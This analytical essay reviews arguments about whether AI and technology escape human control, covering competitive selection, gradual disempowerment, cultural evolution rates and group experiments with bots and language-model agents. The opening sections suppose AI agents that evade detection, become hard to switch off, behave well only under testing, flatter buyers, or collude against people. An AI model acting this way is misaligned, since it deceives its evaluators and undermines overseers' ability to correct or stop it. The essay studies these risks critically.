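Something similar could happen with office software. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better on average and other companies to copy it. Or suppose two agents do the same job, and staff can switch off the first at any time, but switching off the second would halt the payroll. The second is more likely to be running a year later, although nobody designed it to resist being switched off.

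He argues from history that competition has already weakened some safety properties. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and it plays better but is harder to explain. Large language models then gained abilities that their developers had not expected. These examples are good evidence that developers choose performance over transparency, but not that they end up with selfish systems. AlphaZero's methods spread because they won games, which harmed no one.

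The premise about selfishness seems the weaker of the two. Customers decide which AI systems to buy, and most of them presumably want one that does what they ask. This is closer to dog breeding, which has made dogs much friendlier than wolves, than to selection among lions, where nobody decides which ones breed.

Hendrycks's partial answer is that customers can select only for what they can see. A system that merely seems useful, perhaps because it tells people what they want to hear, may sell as well as one that is useful. Tests have the same weakness. Volkswagen installed software that changed how its engines ran during official emissions tests, so its cars passed and then polluted more on the road. An AI system that behaved well only during tests would also pass. Whether selection favours obedient systems or deceptive ones therefore depends on how well buyers and regulators can tell them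 apart, which institutions can try to improve.

The pressure is hardest to resist in war. In a hypothetical case from Hendrycks, leaders believe that giving AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, but that they are certain to lose the war if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. Both sides may rationally take the risk. Yet Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent such struggles and thwart natural selection. He also proposes a coalition of cooperating AI systems, with human help, to restrain selfish ones. He concedes that the coalition would be useless against a system stronger than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against people.

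### Processes that persist when the participants change

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, is less concerned with the character of individual systems. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single human or machine being the cause. In one, highly automated companies supply one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Competitive pressure keeps the web producing, and if one company slows down, others can take over its role.

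Critch calls this kind of pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one "not particularly sensitive to which agents carry out which parts of the process". His examples include wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, wrote in a comment that roles, such as producer and consumer, account for the important outcomes better than particular firms do. To understand a failure, he would ask whether there are monopolies or unions, where regulation fits in, and whether companies are likely to capture the regulator.

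This kind of robustness would defeat an institution that went after companies one at a time, because if a court closed the worst company in the web, another would do the same work. But Gilbert's list consists almost entirely of things that legislatures can change. A process can be insensitive to who takes part in it and very sensitive to the rules, as football is. Replacing the participants can therefore show that a process is agent-agnostic, but not whether anyone controls it. Testing for control requires changing the rules.

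The production web also faces an economic objection. A company that faithfully serves its shareholders could automate as fully and produce as efficiently as its rivals. It is unclear at what point competition would force the company to use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

One possible answer is that it would have to stop paying its shareholders. Suppose two companies of equal size both earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other pays two percentage points to its shareholders and grows at 8%. After 50 years the second company is only 29% of the combined total, but it is 47 times its original size and has paid its shareholders every year. Being overtaken ruins it only if the two companies compete for something in limited supply, such as land or energy, and the larger one can outbid it. Even if shareholders did well, people who own no shares might not.

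### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people. They argue that the economy, culture and the state now serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they cannot neglect people too badly without harming themselves. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

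Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers have received about 60% of that output for over a century. A person can buy a cup of coffee because many others work to supply it, and because the buyer can earn money by doing something useful for someone else. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be able to do most of the remaining tasks.

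Companies would then replace people to keep up with competitors. AI systems are cheap to copy and work without rest, and employers pay no social security contributions on them. Once people expect machines to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which makes the change more likely. As wages become a smaller share of income, households control a smaller share of spending, and producers focus more on other customers. In the milder outcome, people have less influence but may still be rich, through shareholdings or state payments. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, until people can't afford even necessities. Critch's production web scenario depends on the same scarcity.

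The argument about culture begins with the fact that ideas and customs have always needed people to carry them. Useful ones, such as recipes or ways of settling disputes, helped the communities that adopted them. Very harmful ones tended to die out with the people who held them, which limited the damage. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read much of what circulates, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people.

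Kulveit and colleagues describe an early case of a pattern passing between AI systems through the public record. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. But people played a large part. They spread the persona because they found it fascinating, and companies now usually adjust their products to suppress it.

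States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helped make governments more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to extend political rights.

To illustrate the effect on incentives, suppose a government gets 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxing people's earnings. If a bad education policy cuts earnings by 10%, the government loses 8 units. If taxes on AI companies later provide 95 of every 100 units and taxes on earnings provide the other 5, the same policy costs the government half a unit. Ministers may still care about schools, and voters may still punish them for the policy, but the government has much less financial incentive to avoid it.

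Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, are the nearest existing comparison. Their governments need less from taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. AI could weaken another check on governments. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can decline to apply a cruel rule, but a government might build machines that would not refuse. Even if elections continued, politicians could rely on AI to draft laws that few people understood.

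Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages but move the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Such pressures could make it harder for the economy, the government and public opinion to correct one another.

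Dependence may not matter this much. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because pensioners vote and have families who vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. So a state can go on serving people it doesn't need, at least if its institutions were sound to begin with. But Norway still needs Norwegians as soldiers, doctors and officials, and no existing country shows what happens when a state needs almost no one.

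*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes another way humans could lose control, through what governments pay attention to. AI systems that amplify whatever attracts notice would keep governments busy with visible crises. Experts on slower dangers would leave or move to emergency work, and governments would eventually lose the ability to question the systems advising them. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity declines beyond recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. Because these results follow from the simulations' assumptions, they are weak evidence about real governments, and the dates deserve very little weight.

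### Would people push back?

An obvious objection is that people would notice and resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) develops this objection in detail against the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He argues that both include only feedback that makes matters worse and none that would hold the process back. He considers them technologically deterministic because, without such feedback, people in them mostly look on.

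Jedlička describes several ways events could branch. People act on their beliefs about a technology, so widespread fear of AI could change its course before the feared systems exist. He calls a large enough reaction of this kind a "social singularity". Groups who lose work or status may organise, as the Luddites did against power looms in 1811–12 and as Hollywood's writers did in 2023 to demand rules on AI. People whose livelihoods depend on AI may organise to defend it. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger social protection than the United States, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so he thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely. Some people may grow attached to AI companions, while others may rebel against being managed by machines.

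This is a fair criticism of any scenario that treats the public as passive, but Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of it. They give reasons why attempts by states, markets and culture to correct one another may fail, and they argue that AI-assisted surveillance could let a government stop protests before they become effective. They say much less about who would resist and how.

A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. The writers had bargaining power in 2023 because studios could not yet make films without them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that dependence. Resistance should therefore be most effective early, when the harm is least visible, and weaken later, when more people want to resist. This applies less to votes, which count the same whether or not the voter has a job.

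Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived and that suppressed revolts can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that some countries might end up disempowered, or that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them. He shows that gradual disempowerment isn't the only plausible future, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, raise a more basic difficulty. Handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if the delegation erodes people's real influence and every realistic way of restoring it then disappears, and each step needs its own evidence. The paper also argues that even if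 AI capabilities grow faster than the means of controlling them, control may still be adequate for some time if the margin was large at the start.

Breaking the process into steps also shows where someone could interrupt it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six catastrophic AI risks, including gradual loss of control, step by step from the initial hazard to the harm. The mapping is partly meant to help find measures that suit each stage. In gradual disempowerment, a policy that protected incomes would act at an early step, and a rule that preserved human officials' power to overturn automated decisions would act at a later one.

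### Which premises evidence could overturn

The arithmetic of growth rates and the Price equation are true by definition, so no observation could refute them. The disputed premises are empirical.

One premise is that selection outweighs deliberate redesign. To test this for a given product, researchers could measure how much of the change in some trait came from users switching to rivals and how much came from companies altering what they already sold. The premise fails for that product if most of the change came from companies altering it because of a law or a stated policy rather than a competitor's success. The speed of change would be measured separately.

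Hendrycks's expectation that AI systems will be selfish would be wrong if systems that are easy to inspect, correct and switch off kept drawing users away from those that are not. It would gain support if buyers kept choosing systems after finding out that those systems had deceived them.

A single clear case of an agreement that redirected a profitable technology while the parties remained rivals would refute the general claim that rivals cannot jointly set the rules. Testing the more modest claim that such agreements usually come too late for fast-moving technologies would require counting successes and failures.

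Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI replacing human work in general. If labour's share of output stayed near 60% while AI systems took over a large part of today's tasks, that would be strong evidence against the argument. A falling share would be weaker evidence for it than it might seem, because monopoly or cheaper imports can also lower labour's share. They therefore propose recording AI's share of output separately, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

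These arguments also depend on the premise that a main reason institutions serve people is that institutions need them. The best evidence would come from following the same governments as their revenue shifted from wages to AI profits. If schools, health care and civil rights held up as well there as in similar countries without the shift, the premise would be wrong, or at least much less important than the arguments require. Comparing countries at a single date would not settle the question, as Norway illustrates.

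Irreversibility is the hardest premise to test, because proof would come only when it was too late. Recorded conversations can show individuals handing their judgement over to an AI system, but not whether a ministry could take its work back from one. A ministry could test this by switching off its AI systems for a month and seeing whether its staff could still do the work.

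## Measurements: does technology learn faster than living things?

Krisztián Schäffer, who credits the AI model Claude as his co-author, regards machines, buildings and software as a new domain of life. Schäffer and Claude argue that machines evolve faster than carbon-based life, partly because they don't have to carry instructions for reproducing themselves. They point out that the mass of human-made things overtook the mass of everything alive around 2020, at about 1.1 trillion tonnes. *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, a review of evolutionary biology, also claims that technological development "far outpaces" biological evolution, and illustrates the effects with the growth of the human population from about 1 billion to over 8 billion. Neither figure measures a rate of learning. The mass of human-made things, for example, can grow simply because people pour more concrete.

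"Learning from the environment" can mean at least four things, which a robot vacuum cleaner and a cat can illustrate. The vacuum's maker changes the design each year after reading complaints and copying rivals. The factory makes the machines more cheaply as its staff gain practice. An individual vacuum maps the flat and avoids the sofa. The cat learns to leave the room when it hears the motor.

| What changes | What researchers measure | Where people come in |
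|---|---|---|
| A lineage of designs | Change in some trait per year or per generation | They create, copy and choose the variants |
| An industry making a product | Fall in unit cost as output grows | They do the work, invest and improve the process |
| One machine | Performance after a given amount of time or experience | They build it and usually choose its training, though it may then adjust on its own |
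| One animal or person | Performance after a given amount of time or experience | A person may be the learner or the teacher; a wild animal needs neither |

Most of the striking contrasts between technology and living things, such as ten years of change in smartphones against a million years of change in apes, compare different things over different lengths of time.

### Lineages of designs

Biologists often measure evolutionary change in darwins. If a trait has an average value of x₁ at one time and x₂ later, the rate is

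|ln(x₂/x₁)| / Δt

where Δt is the interval in millions of years. Suppose the arrowheads in some region lengthen from 50 to 55 millimetres in a century. Then ln(55/50) is 0.0953, Δt is 0.0001, and the rate is 953 darwins. Another unit, the haldane, measures the change in standard deviations of the trait and counts time in generations. That suits finches better than arrowheads, since it is unclear how long a generation of arrowheads lasts.

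In both units, rates look faster over shorter intervals. In the 1950s the biologist Björn Kurtén noticed many small differences between fossil horses only a few generations apart, but far fewer between species separated by millions of years, according to Quanta Magazine's *Evolution Runs Faster on Short Timescales* (2017).

Reversals are one cause. If the arrowheads shrink back to 50 millimetres in the next century, their rate of change over the two centuries is zero, although they changed at 953 darwins in each century. Measurement error is another cause. Suppose two archaeologists measure identical arrowheads and their results differ by a millimetre. If the finds are ten years apart, the apparent rate is about 1,980 darwins. If they are 10,000 years apart, the same error gives a rate of about 2.

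O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, tested how much of the usual pattern could arise this way. They randomly shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals in 5,886 records of body-size evolution. A curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in rates, and curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% on average. So the pattern contains very little information about evolution. De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reach a similar conclusion from six datasets and recommend looking at how much change accumulates over time, without dividing by the interval.

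In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, the archaeologist Charles Perreault (2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts, including projectile points, cooking pots, clay pipes, window glass and longhouses, with 503 rates for living and fossil animals. The average rate was higher for artefacts (4,709 darwins) than for animals (3,187), but that could have been because the artefacts' changes were measured over shorter intervals. He therefore fitted a line relating rate to interval for each group, on logarithmic scales, and compared the two lines at equal intervals.

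The typical artefact and the typical animal change at the same rate when measured over about a month. Over one year, the artefact changes by about 2.2% (21,989 darwins) and the animal by about 1.5% (14,707 darwins). Over 1,000 years, the artefact changes by 42% (about 349 darwins) and the animal by 6% (about 61 darwins).

Converting Perreault's lines into accumulated change tests whether this result survives the later criticism of rates. On his estimates, the logarithmic change in artefacts grows roughly as the 0.4 power of the interval, and in animals as the 0.2 power. An interval 1,000 times longer goes with about 16 times as much change in artefacts but only about four times as much in animals. Dividing by time can't have produced that difference. Measurement error can't easily explain it either, because error matters most over short intervals, where the two groups are closest.

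Still, nearly all the traits measured are sizes. A longer arrowhead may be no better at killing deer, so a change in its length is a poor measure of how fast people improve anything. Perreault also suspects that his sample misses the fastest cultural changes, because an abrupt change in pottery looks the same in the archaeological record as the arrival of new people with different pots.

*The pace of modern culture* (Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues, 2020) came to what looks like the opposite conclusion, finding that cultural artefacts and wild animals changed at broadly similar rates. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture's Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the researchers analysed 17,094 songs from the US charts between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models sold in the US between 1950 and 2010, 2,203 novels published between 1840 and 1890, and 170,577 clinical articles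 from the *British Medical Journal*. They tracked traits such as loud guitars, engine power, wheelbase and article subjects, and compared them with traits of wild animals that biologists had studied for decades, including Darwin's finches and the scarlet tiger moth.

The choice of animals accounts for much of the disagreement. Lambert and colleagues used populations that biologists had watched hoping to see evolution happen, and describe their rates of change as near the upper limit for living things. Perreault's sample was much broader. His lines imply that over 50 years a typical artefact changes by about 11% and a typical animal by about 3%, and a fast-evolving moth could easily change as much as the artefact.

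They also disagree about how to account for generation length. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the animals in the newer study breed about once a year, and thinks the comparison should be with a species whose generations are as long as ours. When he recalculated the rates per generation in his own paper, assuming 20 years for humans, culture was still faster. Leroi replies that a pop song can inspire other songs, its "offspring", within about a year, so an animal that breeds yearly is a reasonable match. But he agrees that even the slowest of his cultural objects evolve faster than human biology. The two are answering different questions, and Perreault's is the better one for deciding whether culture lets people adapt faster than their genes would.

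Neither sample includes computers or phones. Leroi could not get suitable data on them, but he told Inside Science that computers would almost certainly prove to evolve very fast compared with living things. This seems likely, but it is a guess about the technologies that make the claim interesting.

The measured speed of change also depends on the trait chosen. Leroi says that songs change while the music stays much the same, and he attributes this to people's love of the familiar. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, measured turnover instead. Albums that reached number one used to take more than a month to get there, but now albums either enter at number one or never reach it. The number of chart-topping albums has risen from about a dozen a year to about 40. The "speed of change" in pop music could therefore mean either the rising turnover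 of hits or the slow change in their sound.

The board game Go provides a longer record. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games between human players, mostly professionals, from 1600 to 2024. New openings became more common in the early twentieth century, rarer during the Cold War, and more common again with the internet and programs such as AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But the programs disrupted the mix of human openings only modestly and briefly. People sometimes cause more abrupt changes. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised one move in a popular opening, and it vanished from professional play despite a respectable record of wins.

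If we compare lineages, technology learns faster than human genes, and artefacts in general probably learn faster than animals over centuries. This is not true of every artefact and every living thing, and the claim is even harder to defend if bacteria are included.

It also credits technology with speed that comes from people. Perreault expected culture to be fast because people deliberately improve what they inherit and can copy from anyone, not only from their parents. Schäffer and Claude also concede this when they write that "Intelligent Guidance", meaning human designers, chains machines to humanity.

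### Cheaper with every doubling

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making an aeroplane falls by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubles. Suppose the percentage is 20%. After n doublings the cost is

C = C₀ × 0.8ⁿ

where C₀ is the cost at the start. If total output has grown from x₀ to x, the number of doublings is log₂(x/x₀). Substituting this for n gives

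C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(log₂ 0.8) = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−0.322)

This is Wright's law, with an exponent that depends on the product. Ten doublings of total output multiply it by 1,024 and reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the original. Each doubling takes as many units as all earlier production, so each additional unit lowers the cost by less, even though every doubling lowers it by the same percentage.

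Moore's law, in its general form, says instead that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. The two are easy to confuse. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and total output grows as e^(gt), eliminating t gives

C = C₀ × (x/x₀)^(−m/g)

which is Wright's law again. For example, if output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 7% a year, and someone who looks only at the calendar will think that time is doing the work.

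The difference matters for the question of control because under Moore's law progress comes whatever anyone does, while under Wright's it comes from making things, which people can choose to do more or less of. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws and four other formulas on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past date and compared its forecast with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's law was close behind, because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that when one law forecasts too high or too low, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

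So good forecasts from Moore's law are not evidence that technology advances by itself. To separate the explanations, researchers would need technologies whose production fell sharply or was deliberately increased. Nagy and colleagues had few cases of falling production. Solar panels are a case where policy helped increase it.

Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues predicted that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error that put it between 3 and 12 cents. For 2030 they predicted 2 cents, with a range from 0.4 to 11. The trend is useful for forecasting, but after twenty years the top of the range is more than 25 times the bottom.

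*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) improved on this by treating cost as a random walk with drift. If a shortage pushes solar prices 10% above their trend, the older method predicts that they will return to the trend line, while the random walk predicts that they will fall at the usual rate from the higher level. Shocks therefore accumulate, and uncertainty grows with time. The model described the actual forecast errors well when tested on 53 technologies. It gave a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

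The same paper shows that not all technologies improve. The inflation-adjusted price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. But the price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity generally became two or three times more expensive.

There is no obvious living thing to compare with a solar industry. An oak presumably uses about as many resources to make its ten-thousandth acorn as its first. Some of the fall in the industry's costs isn't learning, since larger factories often make each unit more cheaply even if nobody in them discovers anything. A formula based only on annual output forecast costs nearly as well as Wright's law, which uses cumulative output, except over short periods. If learning means making things more cheaply with experience, it is hard to say what "faster than living things"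 would mean, and the people who run the industry do most of the learning.

### One machine against one animal

The claim sounds most like one about technology itself when a single machine does the learning, because that machine may adjust without an engineer redesigning it.

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that present systems are poor at learning new tasks without losing old skills. A neural network learns by changing its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on training examples. If engineers train it on one task and then only on another, it often loses the earlier skill, because nothing in the second round of training penalises it for getting worse at the first task. Mixing old examples into the new training helps, but Erden considers this impractical for a machine that has to keep learning for years, because the stock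 of old examples keeps growing.

Large language models can also adapt without changing their parameters, by using information in their context, the text and other material available to them at the moment. Erden objects that this adaptation is temporary. A person who learned a new card game last week can still play it today, but a model that learned it in one session can't play it in a new one unless a person or program kept notes for it.

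Recent results suggest that this temporary kind of learning goes further than Erden's criticism implies. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, places AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments where they must work out what to do. Humans can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

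The foundation also reported a score of 99.9% for Astra on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows a model what has happened in the test and passes on its actions. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't depend on the provider and so allows a like-for-like comparison between models. The 99.9% came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Better context management could help in a long task, because a system that discards the wrong observation may have to discover the same rule again.

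The higher score is more relevant for someone who wants to know what the complete product can do, since people also take notes. The difference between the two scores does not show progress over time. OpenAI's engineers designed part of what produced the higher score, so it does not measure the model alone.

Neither score shows that the machine learns faster than a person. Humans also solve every environment, so 99.9% is effectively a tie. The series of models improved quickly, from 0.50% to 62.7% in about half a year, but people redesigned and retrained the models between tests. This is again learning in the lineage sense. The ability to learn improved at a remarkable rate, but that rate doesn't measure how quickly any single system learns.

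Learning speed also depends on whether one counts hours or experience. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave a program called AlphaGo Zero only the rules and had it play itself. In three days it played 4.9 million games and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero learned in much less time than any human could, but it needed many more games.

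Large language models also learn from far more words than children do. Developers commonly train them on trillions of words, while a child has met roughly 100 million by the age of 13. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) organised a contest, described in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, to train language models on no more than 100 million words.

Animals can learn from very little experience. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice explore a branching maze with water hidden at one of its ends. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, they report that the mice could run the correct route after about ten rewards. The researchers estimate that this was about 1,000 times faster than mice learn in a standard laboratory task with two choices. Unlike the standard task, finding water in a tunnel is close to what mice evolved to do. How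 much experience an animal needs therefore depends heavily on whether its ancestors faced similar problems.

Comparing a newborn mouse with AlphaGo Zero is difficult because the mouse inherits the results of a long evolutionary history, while AlphaGo Zero began with random settings. One could treat a model's training as its equivalent of evolution and measure only what it learns afterwards. The trillions of words used to train a language model would then not count against it, and the fair test would be its performance in a new environment. If training is instead treated as childhood, the machines seem to learn very inefficiently. I see no neutral way to choose between these views in the abstract, but a buyer who wants a robot that can adapt to a new kitchen should care about how well it learns there.

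Machines already learn some things in less time than any living creature, chiefly where they can practise in fast simulations. Most of the evidence suggests that animals and people need less experience to learn, though the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that this gap is closing for some kinds of problem.

### Speed and control

Even if technology did learn faster than living things in every sense, that would not show that people had lost control of it, because a controller doesn't have to learn as fast as the thing it controls. Influenza viruses evolve far faster than humans, but health agencies partly control them by choosing new vaccine strains every year, which prevents many of the deaths the viruses would otherwise cause.

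As in the intervention test, control depends on whether the response comes in time. Suppose a safety agency takes six months to review a household robot, and the manufacturer replaces the design every four months. If sales can begin before the review ends, the agency is too slow to keep control, because each robot is off the market by the time the agency reaches a verdict.

But the agency can change the arrangement without learning any faster. If the manufacturer needs approval before it sells a new design, and the agency reviews one design at a time, the manufacturer can release at most two a year. Or, instead of regulating the design, the agency can limit injuries per 100,000 robots and set penalties high enough to influence the manufacturer. The limit applies to any version on sale, but it works only if someone counts the injuries and they aren't catastrophic.

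Rapid learning can increase control when people choose what the machine learns to do. A heating system that quickly learns how a building loses warmth will hold the chosen temperature better than one that learns slowly. Rapid learning becomes a problem if the system gets better at something else, such as warming the thermostat to the chosen temperature while the rooms stay cold.

Speed is therefore a stronger reason to expect trouble for institutions that inspect particular designs after release than for those that control release or regulate results. A rule written in March 2026 on the assumption that AI systems couldn't learn unfamiliar environments would have been out of date by September. Whether that mattered would depend on the rule's purpose and how quickly the institution could revise it.

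Schäffer and Claude expect the human role in design to shrink as AI improves. None of the measurements of lineages or production covers a technology that kept improving after people stopped designing, making and choosing it. A useful experiment would be to remove the engineers from one part of a product's development and see whether the designs kept improving, and by whose standard. If they improved by the company's standard, the company would have delegated the work but kept control of the goal.

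## Laboratory experiments on groups of people and machines

The sceptical case depends on several claims that researchers can test separately. One of them, which Alain illustrated with fishing boats, is that designs can improve even if the people who copy them don't know why they work.

### Faster wheels, same understanding

Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that people could slide in or out. Weights near the axle make a wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre weight can give it a better start, so a good design balances the two.

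In each of fourteen chains, five French university students worked on the wheel in turn. Each student had five attempts. All but the first in each chain began by seeing the previous student's last two designs and how they had performed. Part of the pay depended on how well the next student did. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would reach the bottom first.

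The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and the fifth students' averaged 145.7. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so four handovers closed nearly three quarters of the gap. Average scores on the prediction test showed no real change, going from 4.60 to 4.47 out of 10.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at a similar rate, but the theories narrowed what students tried. Students who inherited a theory about keeping weight near the axle understood that effect better than students without a theory, but understood the off-centre effect worse.

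People can improve a design they misunderstand. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such research, concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for this. How far this generalises is less certain. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* mentions a second study in the same framework in which understanding did help improve performance. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that the students in the wheel experiment worked in a sedentary, largely solitary setting and already knew some physics from school. They also didn't search at random, since their off-centre wheels tended to have the extra weight on the side where it helped.

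Understanding probably matters more when circumstances change, as *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues. A student who has only copied fast wheels has little basis for adjusting the design if someone replaces the one-metre track with a ten-metre one, where a good start helps less.

The experiment also weakens Haff's argument that people's poor understanding of the technosphere is a sign that they can't regulate it. The students made the wheel faster without understanding it, because they could see how each design performed and keep what worked. The result doesn't support self-direction under the target test, since the researchers chose speed as the goal and paid people to pursue it.

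### Three bots in a network of people

Even simple machines can change what a group of people achieves. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments*, recruited 4,000 people to play a colouring game in 230 online networks, each with 20 positions. *局部随机行为机器人可促进人类整体协作* (2017), a Chinese commentary on the experiment, explains the rules. Each player chose orange, green or purple and could see only their neighbours' colours. The group won if, within five minutes, no two neighbours had the same colour.

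Such a group can get stuck even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours and both are orange. Each also has a green neighbour and a purple neighbour, so neither can avoid a clash by switching. The other players have no clashes and therefore no reason to change colour. The group can succeed only if someone changes colour anyway, which may create a new clash for a while.

A program that sometimes picks a colour at random will occasionally make such a move. According to the paper's supplementary information, the researchers ran 30 control sessions with only people and 20 sessions for each type of bot. Each bot session had three bots and 17 people. The bots differed in how randomly they behaved and in their position in the network. Slightly random bots in central positions shortened the median time to a solution by 55.6%, and helped most when the problem was hard. They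 also changed how people played with one another, so the benefit spread beyond the bots' neighbours.

*Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (2021) reports that randomness also helps groups made up only of programs. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the structure of the problem rather than from a special influence machines have over people.

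*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) reports a later experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public-goods game, which tests whether people will pay to benefit others. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but it rose from 60.4% to 79.4% when bots intervened in people's choice of partners.

A few simple programs had these large effects, but the experiments show people using machines to steer other people. The researchers chose the goal, the amount of randomness and the bots' positions. The economist Gächter suggests using the method to find the positions and amount of randomness that would produce a desired outcome in other networks. Someone with worse intentions could presumably do the same, and the group's members would then lose control to whoever ran the bots.

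### Conventions that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) set up groups of 24 agents, all running on the same language model, and repeatedly drew two at random. Each of the two picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Nobody told the agents which letter to agree on. An agent's prompt described its last five meetings but did not mention that it belonged to a group.

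Every group nonetheless converged on a single letter, with each of the four models tested. Three models converged within 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged, at about the same speed.

Some letters won much more often than others, although each should have won about equally often if all were equally attractive. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to Q and M. With no history, Llama 3.1 picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. By their third meeting, agents picked M about 56% of the time, and the difference grew as more agents met others already using M.

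The bias came from how the model responded to its history. After an agent had failed to match twice, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, it picked M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, so that it had played Q against M and then M against Q, it picked Q only 45.1% of the time. An impartial agent would have been as likely to pick M in the first case as Q in the second.

The bias is absent from a single agent's first choice, but a tester could find it by giving the agent the right history, as the researchers did. The number of possible histories makes this difficult. With two letters, five meetings can go in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways. With ten letters, they can go in 100⁵, or ten billion, ways. A safety test of isolated agents would therefore miss most of what they might do in a group, and testing groups directly seems much more practical.

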